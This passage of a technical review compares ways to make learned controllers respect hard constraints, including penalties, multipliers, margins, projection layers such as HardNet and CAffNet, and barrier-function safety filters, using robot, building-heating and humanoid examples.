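|---|---|---|
| 1 | 241.8 | 1,218.3 |
| 10 | 252.8 | 902.8 |
| 100 | 376.6 | 18.93 |
| 1,000 | 413.9 | 5.56 |
| 10,000 | 456.9 | 5.20 |
| 100,000 | 486.6 | 2.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 512.0 | 0.75 |
| ADMM | 469.8 | 0.39 |

Raising the weight from 10 to 100 removed 98 per cent of the violation score and raised the cost by 49 per cent. Further increases had uneven effects. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 raised the cost by 10 per cent but lowered the violation score by only 6 per cent.

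The robot still broke the speed limit when the speed penalty had a weight of a million, and this was the only setting at which it hit the obstacle. The penalty for approaching the obstacle had a weight of 10 throughout, so it was probably too small to matter next to the speed penalty. When a controller has several soft constraints, raising the weight of one makes the others relatively less important.

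ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, keeps a separate copy of every training trajectory and repeats three steps. It trains the network to reduce the objective function while keeping its trajectories close to the copies. It then moves each copy to the nearest trajectory within the limits, which for a speed limit means clipping the speeds. Finally, it updates a set of multipliers that push the network's trajectories and the copies together. ADMM left about half as much violation as the heaviest penalty did, with an objective value 8 per cent lower.

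The copies always satisfy the limits, but the network's own trajectories do so only if they match the copies, and Giacomelli and colleagues have no proof that they will. In their second example, a system of three water tanks, they started ADMM from the best of five penalty-trained controllers. ADMM reduced the constraint penalty by about 20 per cent without raising the cost, but the pump voltage still changed too quickly at the start of the runs.

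### Learning the weight as a multiplier

Instead of choosing the weight, an engineer can let the training program adjust it. After each batch of rollouts, the program compares the average residual $\bar r$ with a permitted average $\epsilon$ and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\bar r-\epsilon)\big).$$

The weight rises while the average residual is above the limit and falls while it is below, at a speed set by the step size $\eta$. This update controls only the average, so single steps may break the constraint by any amount as long as enough other steps have small residuals.

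*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) compares a multiplier with a fixed penalty and a projection layer. The researchers trained policies to heat and cool simulated commercial buildings, keeping every zone within its comfort band while minimizing energy use and carbon emissions. All three policies used the same network and reinforcement learning algorithm. The projection layer uses a model of the building to predict which commands will keep each zone in its band, then replaces the policy's command with the nearest of these.

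The table gives the total loss per step and the part due to discomfort, both in thousandths, for buildings and climates held out of training.

| Training steps | Fixed weight, total / comfort | Multiplier, total / comfort | Projection, total / comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 / 21.9 | 93.2 / 21.3 | 61.4 / 0.14 |
| 400,000 | 49.9 / 5.7 | 46.6 / 2.2 | 43.7 / 0.10 |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 / 10.1 | 37.8 / 0.6 | 40.0 / 0.12 |
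| 3 million | 47.1 / 21.2 | 28.0 / 1.6 | 57.2 / 0.13 |

The multiplier eventually gave the lowest total loss, but its final comfort loss of 1.6 was about 12 times the projection's and five times the permitted average of 0.3. During training, the average comfort loss fell below 0.3 only in batches that happened to simulate an almost empty building, where discomfort hardly counts. The multiplier therefore kept rising, from 1 to 50 in one run and 61 in the other.

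The fixed-weight policy never learned to keep the zones comfortable, although its weight was about four times the constraint's multiplier, which Chen and colleagues estimated separately. With that weight, a perfect optimiser would have met the requirement, so the failure came from training. They conjecture that training failed because all zones share one reward, which dilutes the effect of a violation in any single zone.

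A single weight, whether chosen or learned, also has to suit every building. Chen and colleagues tested this by running a model predictive controller with a hard constraint and with a soft constraint at several weights. On the 30 training scenarios, the best weight scored 0.2 per cent better than the hard constraint. It scored 3.9 per cent worse on 48 new buildings and 11.6 per cent worse in Phoenix, because the multiplier differs between buildings and climates. A weight ten times as large matched the hard constraint everywhere.

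They also show that a soft constraint can be the better choice when nobody minds a slightly cold room, because heating it further is then a waste. When they re-scored the same runs with comfort worth a hundredth as much, a soft constraint with a low weight beat the hard one by 28 per cent.

### Multipliers that oscillate

A multiplier that can fall as well as rise may never settle, as in Müller and colleagues' simulations. Suppose that the cost is $-x$ and the constraint is $x\le 0$, so the solution is $x=0$ with a multiplier of 1. Gradient steps on the cost and the multiplier are then

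$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,(1-\lambda),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta\,x.$$

While $\lambda$ is below 1, $x$ rises. Once $x$ is positive, $\lambda$ rises too, but $x$ keeps growing until $\lambda$ passes 1. By the time $x$ is back at zero, $\lambda$ is well above 1 and pushes $x$ far into the permitted region, where $\lambda$ starts to fall again. The pair circles the solution, and every step takes it slightly further away, by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. On average $x$ is about right, but it violates the constraint about half the time. On this problem, a fixed squared penalty with weight $w$ instead settles at a constant violation of $1/(2w)$ if the step size is small enough.

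In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) found this difference in practice. Their agents had to explore an environment as evenly as possible while keeping an expected safety cost below a limit. They compared a squared penalty with a primal-dual method, which trains the policy and a multiplier together. They tuned the primal-dual method first.

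In a grid world, 92 per cent of the policies trained with the penalty were within 0.01 of the limit or below it, compared with 51 per cent for the primal-dual method. These figures cover the policies from the last 1,000 rounds of training in each of ten runs. In a task that involved swinging up a pole on a cart without moving the cart too far, the figures were 94 and 53 per cent. An engineer who stops training at an arbitrary moment is therefore much more likely to get a compliant policy by using the penalty.

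The penalty weight was also easy to choose. In the grid world, Wolf and colleagues found that once the weight was large enough, raising it further made little difference to how well the final policy explored. Larger weights did slow training, which took about 2,200 rounds to converge with a weight of 0.005 and 10,000 with a weight of 100.

In the heating study, the multiplier did much better than the fixed penalty, which seems to contradict this result. However, that multiplier rose throughout training, so it acted like a steadily increasing penalty weight and had little chance to oscillate. The penalties also differ, because Chen and colleagues penalised discomfort at every step, while Wolf and colleagues penalised only the amount by which the expected total exceeded its limit. Wolf and colleagues' penalty method therefore also controls an average, and a policy that passes their test may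 still break a requirement at individual steps.

### Tightening the constraint by a margin

If a policy usually ends up slightly beyond its limit, the engineer can train it with a stricter limit. In the squared-penalty example, the machine's preferred position is one unit beyond its limit, and with a penalty weight of 100 it stops 0.0099 units too far. Training with a limit that is 0.01 units stricter makes it stop exactly at the true limit, which is the solution of the constrained problem.

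The correct margin, like the correct weight, depends on the state. If the preferred position is 10 units beyond the limit, the margin has to be 0.1. Using 0.1 everywhere makes the easier machine stop 0.089 short of its limit and raises its cost from 1 to 1.19.

A margin need not reduce performance much. In Karg and colleagues' kite simulation, a 4-metre margin prevented nearly all violations and lowered average thrust by only 1.5 per cent. Giacomelli and colleagues likewise penalised their robot for coming within 1.1 times the distance at which it would touch the obstacle. At every penalty weight, the robot sometimes entered this margin, but it hit the obstacle only when the speed penalty's weight was a million.

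A margin has to cover the policy's largest error in any state, including states that nobody tested. It also uses up space, so in a narrow corridor the margins on the two sides may leave no room for the robot.

### Penalties that start before the limit

An early penalty starts while the policy is still safe and grows as the policy approaches the limit. It therefore provides a gradient before a violation occurs, where an ordinary penalty provides none.

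*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* limits quantities such as a humanoid robot's joint acceleration and the rate at which its commands change. The simulator may end a training run early, so that the policy loses all its later rewards. The probability of early termination is zero until a quantity reaches 70 per cent of its limit, then rises to a preset value at the limit and keeps rising beyond it. For the arms, the preset value is 0.5 per step, and the probability is already 0.375 at 85 per cent of the limit.

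With this setting, at least one upper-body joint exceeded its acceleration limit at 0.10 per cent of time steps, or about once in a 1,000-step run. Starting the penalty at 90 per cent of the limit raised this to 0.16 per cent. Starting it at 50 per cent made training collapse, and violations rose to 3.5 per cent of steps. This is probably because a joint at only 60 per cent of its limit then has an 18 per cent chance of ending the run at every step, so the run lasts about six steps on average and the policy learns little. A steeper penalty halved the remaining violations, but increased the error in the robot's walking speed from 0.30 to 0.35 m/s.

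The speed penalty in Giacomelli and colleagues' experiment also starts before the robot reaches its speed limit. It applies whenever the robot closes more than 20 per cent of the remaining gap to the limit in one step. A robot moving at 0.4 m/s can reach 0.42 m/s at the next step without a penalty, but not 0.45 m/s. As the table of weights shows, starting the penalty early did not eliminate violations either.

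### Projecting the command

A projection layer leaves a permitted command alone and moves any other command into the permitted set. For one linear inequality $a^\top u\le b$, the permitted command nearest to the network's output $\hat u$ is

$$u=\hat u-\frac{a}{\|a\|^2}\,\max\big(0,\ a^\top\hat u-b\big).$$

Min and Azizan give an example with two outputs, in which the first must be at least as large as the second, so $a=[-1,1]$ and $b=0$. If the network outputs $[3,5]$, the residual and $\|a\|^2$ are both 2, so the layer subtracts $[-1,1]$ and returns $[4,4]$.

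For the robot approaching a wall, the barrier condition requires braking of at least $2v-d$, so the layer returns the larger of the network's braking and $2v-d$. At 4 metres from the wall and 3 m/s, the robot brakes at 2 m/s² even if the network outputs zero.

Gradients can pass through the layer, so the network can train with it in place. In the example, raising both outputs by the same amount changes the result, but slightly raising one and lowering the other has no effect. The network therefore keeps learning which point on the boundary is best.

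HardNet extends the formula to several constraints, $b^l\le Au\le b^u$, where each row of the matrix $A$ belongs to one constraint:

$$u=\hat u+A^{+}\big[\max(0,\ b^l-A\hat u)-\max(0,\ A\hat u-b^u)\big],\qquad A^{+}=A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}.$$

This works because $AA^+$ is the identity matrix, so each violated constraint moves exactly to its limit and the value of every other constraint stays the same. The inverse exists only if the rows of $A$ are linearly independent, so there can't be more rows than outputs.

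HardNet does not always return the nearest permitted command. Suppose $u_1\le 1$ and $u_1+u_2\le 2$, and the network outputs $[2,-1]$. The nearest permitted command is $[1,-1]$, but HardNet returns $[1,0]$ because it keeps $u_1+u_2$ at 1. If the second constraint were $u_1+0.01u_2\le 2$ instead, HardNet would return $[1,99]$. When two constraints are nearly parallel, the layer can output very large commands unless the constraints also limit their size.

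Min and Azizan prove that the layer does not limit which constraint-satisfying functions a network can represent. It can also improve accuracy. They trained networks to fit a curve from 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2, then tested them between −2 and 2. HardNet's mean squared error was 0.16, compared with 1.85 for an ordinary network and 2.36 for one with a penalty. The constraint gave HardNet information about regions without training data, where the penalty did not help because it applied only at the training points.

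### Searching over subsets of constraints

CAffNet removes the limit on the number of constraints. If some command satisfies a set of linear inequalities, the set has boundary points with no more constraints at their limits than there are outputs. CAffNet therefore goes through the subsets of constraints up to that size and, for each one, computes a candidate command that puts those constraints exactly at their limits. It discards every candidate that breaks another constraint and returns the remaining one nearest to the network's output. A second network can shift the candidates along the boundary, so training isn't restricted to the nearest point.

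A robot with 13 constraints and two commands has 91 candidates, which is manageable, but 20 constraints on ten outputs would give 616,665. Zhao and colleagues later proposed a lighter version that uses only the smallest and largest subsets, but it would still need 184,776 candidates in the larger case.

Switching between candidates can also make the command jump when the state changes only slightly. Zhao and colleagues prove that the robot stays in its safe set despite these jumps, but real actuators may not follow such sudden changes.

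### Gradient corrections

DC3 can handle nonlinear constraints, for which there is usually no projection formula. The network predicts some of the outputs, and the program computes the rest from the equality constraints. The program then takes a fixed number of gradient steps to reduce any violation of the inequality constraints.

These steps can stop short of the permitted set. If $\|a\|=1$ and each step follows the gradient of the squared residual with a step size of 0.1, each step removes 20 per cent of the remaining residual, so 11 per cent of the violation remains after ten steps. More steps would help but take longer, and larger steps can overshoot and break another constraint. Min and Azizan note that DC3 is sensitive to both the number of steps and their size, and that its guarantee holds only for linear constraints and in the limit of many steps. On their wheeled robot, DC3 left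 about as much violation as the penalty alone.

### Filters that solve a problem at every step

A barrier-function quadratic program is a projection that a numerical solver carries out while the machine is running. At each state $x$, it takes the command $u_{\text{nom}}$ from any controller and solves

$$\min_{u}\ \|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h_i(x,u)\ge-\alpha h_i(x)\ \text{ for every barrier } i,$$

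together with the limits on the command. With a single barrier and no command limits, the answer is the same as the projection formula.

In their experiment with a point robot and three obstacles, Zhao and colleagues also tested an optimal-decay version of the filter, which lets the solver adjust $\alpha$ at each step. This nearly halved the cost, from 1,095 to 574, when $\alpha$ started at 0.1, but made no difference when it started at 10.

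A predictive safety filter plans further ahead. At each step, a solver searches for a sequence of commands that obeys the constraints and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still. The first command should be as close as possible to the network's proposed command. If the solver finds no such sequence, the machine carries out the rest of the last safe plan. If the robot can brake at 2.5 m/s², this filter would let it approach the wall at 3 m/s until it was about 1.8 metres away, the distance it needs to stop. The barrier $h=d-v$ requires it to start slowing down no later than 3 metres from the wall.

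Engineers can add either filter to a finished controller, including one somebody else trained, but the combination may perform badly. Suppose a robot heads straight for a wide obstacle and its network always commands "forward". At the edge of the safe set, the nearest permitted command is to stop. The state then no longer changes, so the network and the filter repeat the same outputs and the robot stays there permanently.

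This happened to the *CAffNet* robot when Zhao and colleagues added the projection only after training. In the point-robot experiment, a network trained with a penalty steered the robot towards a gap between two obstacles, and the filter intervened too late to keep it from getting trapped. The network trained with its projection layer avoided the gap, because getting stuck had led to a high training loss and the network had learned to choose another route. Zhao and colleagues report that the robot got stuck more often in general with the filtered network, but they give no count.

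Training with the layer in place is not always enough. In the heating study, the projected policy's energy and carbon losses began to rise after about 1.3 million steps, although its comfort loss stayed low. Chen and colleagues have not found the cause. One possible cause is that their algorithm credited the command the policy chose, while the building received the projected one. HardNet and CAffNet avoid this mismatch because they pass gradients through the layer.

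### What the guarantees assume

A barrier-based guarantee requires a valid barrier function, one for which every state in the safe set has an available command that meets the barrier condition. The barrier $h=d-v$ is invalid if the robot can brake at no more than 2.5 m/s², because at 3 metres and 3 m/s it has to brake at 3 m/s². The barrier $h=d-v^2/5$ is valid for the same brakes, because full braking keeps it from falling. Checking validity is difficult for a complicated machine. For their point robot, Zhao and colleagues assume that the barrier they built from the obstacles' edges is valid.

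Barriers that are valid individually can still conflict. A car that is too close to the vehicle in front has to brake, but braking may bring it too close to the vehicle behind. If no command satisfies both constraints, the quadratic program has no solution and CAffNet has no candidates left. A projection layer that ignores the actuator limits will still return a command, such as braking at 3 m/s². The brakes deliver only 2.5 m/s², and the car leaves its safe set even though the layer's output satisfied the constraint.

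The software needs a rule for cases where no command satisfies the constraints. In the heating study, for example, a cold building can't always reach its comfort band at once. When no command would keep a zone in its band, the learned policy's command went through unchanged, while the hard-constrained predictive controller chose the smallest possible violation. Choosing the smallest violation is usually the better rule for safety.

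The model also has to be accurate. The projection in the heating study guarantees only that the predicted temperature is in the band, which is one reason its comfort loss was never zero. A margin can cover the model's error if the engineer knows how large that error can be, but not if the disturbances have no upper limit, as in Giacomelli and colleagues' robot experiment, where random noise could push the speed over the limit whatever the controller did.

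The proof behind the barrier condition requires it to hold at every instant, but a digital controller holds each command for a short time $T$. Suppose that a robot's command is its speed towards a wall, and the condition limits this speed to $\alpha d$. If it drives at exactly that speed, its distance after one period is

$$d_{k+1}=(1-\alpha T)\,d_k.$$

The distance becomes negative if $T$, the time between commands, is longer than $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha=10$ per second and a new command every 0.15 seconds, a robot 10 cm from the wall drives toward it at 1 m/s. It would cover 15 cm before the next command, so it hits the wall even though the command was permitted when the controller computed it. Issuing commands more often or using a smaller $\alpha$ would prevent this.

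Finally, the layer enforces only the constraints that the designer wrote down, so a robot with barriers for three known obstacles can still run into a fourth. *CAffNet* warns that its guarantee doesn't show that the list of constraints is complete or that real conditions match the tests, and recommends independent validation and monitoring.

### What enforcement costs

HardNet lowered task performance by about 8 per cent on the wheeled robot, but an overcautious barrier condition can lower it by far more.

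Training also takes longer. For the wheeled robot, it took 255 minutes with the penalty, 370 with HardNet and 638 with DC3. In the *CAffNet* control experiment, each pass through the training data took about four times as long with CAffNet as with the penalty.

The table compares computing times on the test sets from Min and Azizan and from Zhao and colleagues. The last column is for a quadratic program in the first and third rows and for a general-purpose solver in the fourth.

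| Task | Penalised network | Network with built-in constraints | Solver at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, two obstacles | 0.22 ms | 2.71 ms (HardNet) | 579 ms |
| Robot with 13 constraints | 43 ms | 1,563 ms (CAffNet) | not tested |
| Point robot, three obstacles | 440 ms | 11,340 ms (CAffNet) | 13,570–14,460 ms |
| 1,000 optimisation problems | 1.2 ms | 1,298 ms (CAffNet) | 25,707 ms |

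HardNet was more than 200 times as fast as the solver on the wheeled robot. CAffNet, which also avoids a solver, was only about a fifth faster than the quadratic programs on the point robot.

Whether these times matter depends on the machine. A drone may need a new command every few milliseconds, but the heating system needs one every five minutes, and its hard-constrained predictive controller took at most about 0.14 seconds per step on one processor core. On the hidden test buildings, that controller scored 0.012 and the best of the three learned policies scored 0.035 (lower is better).
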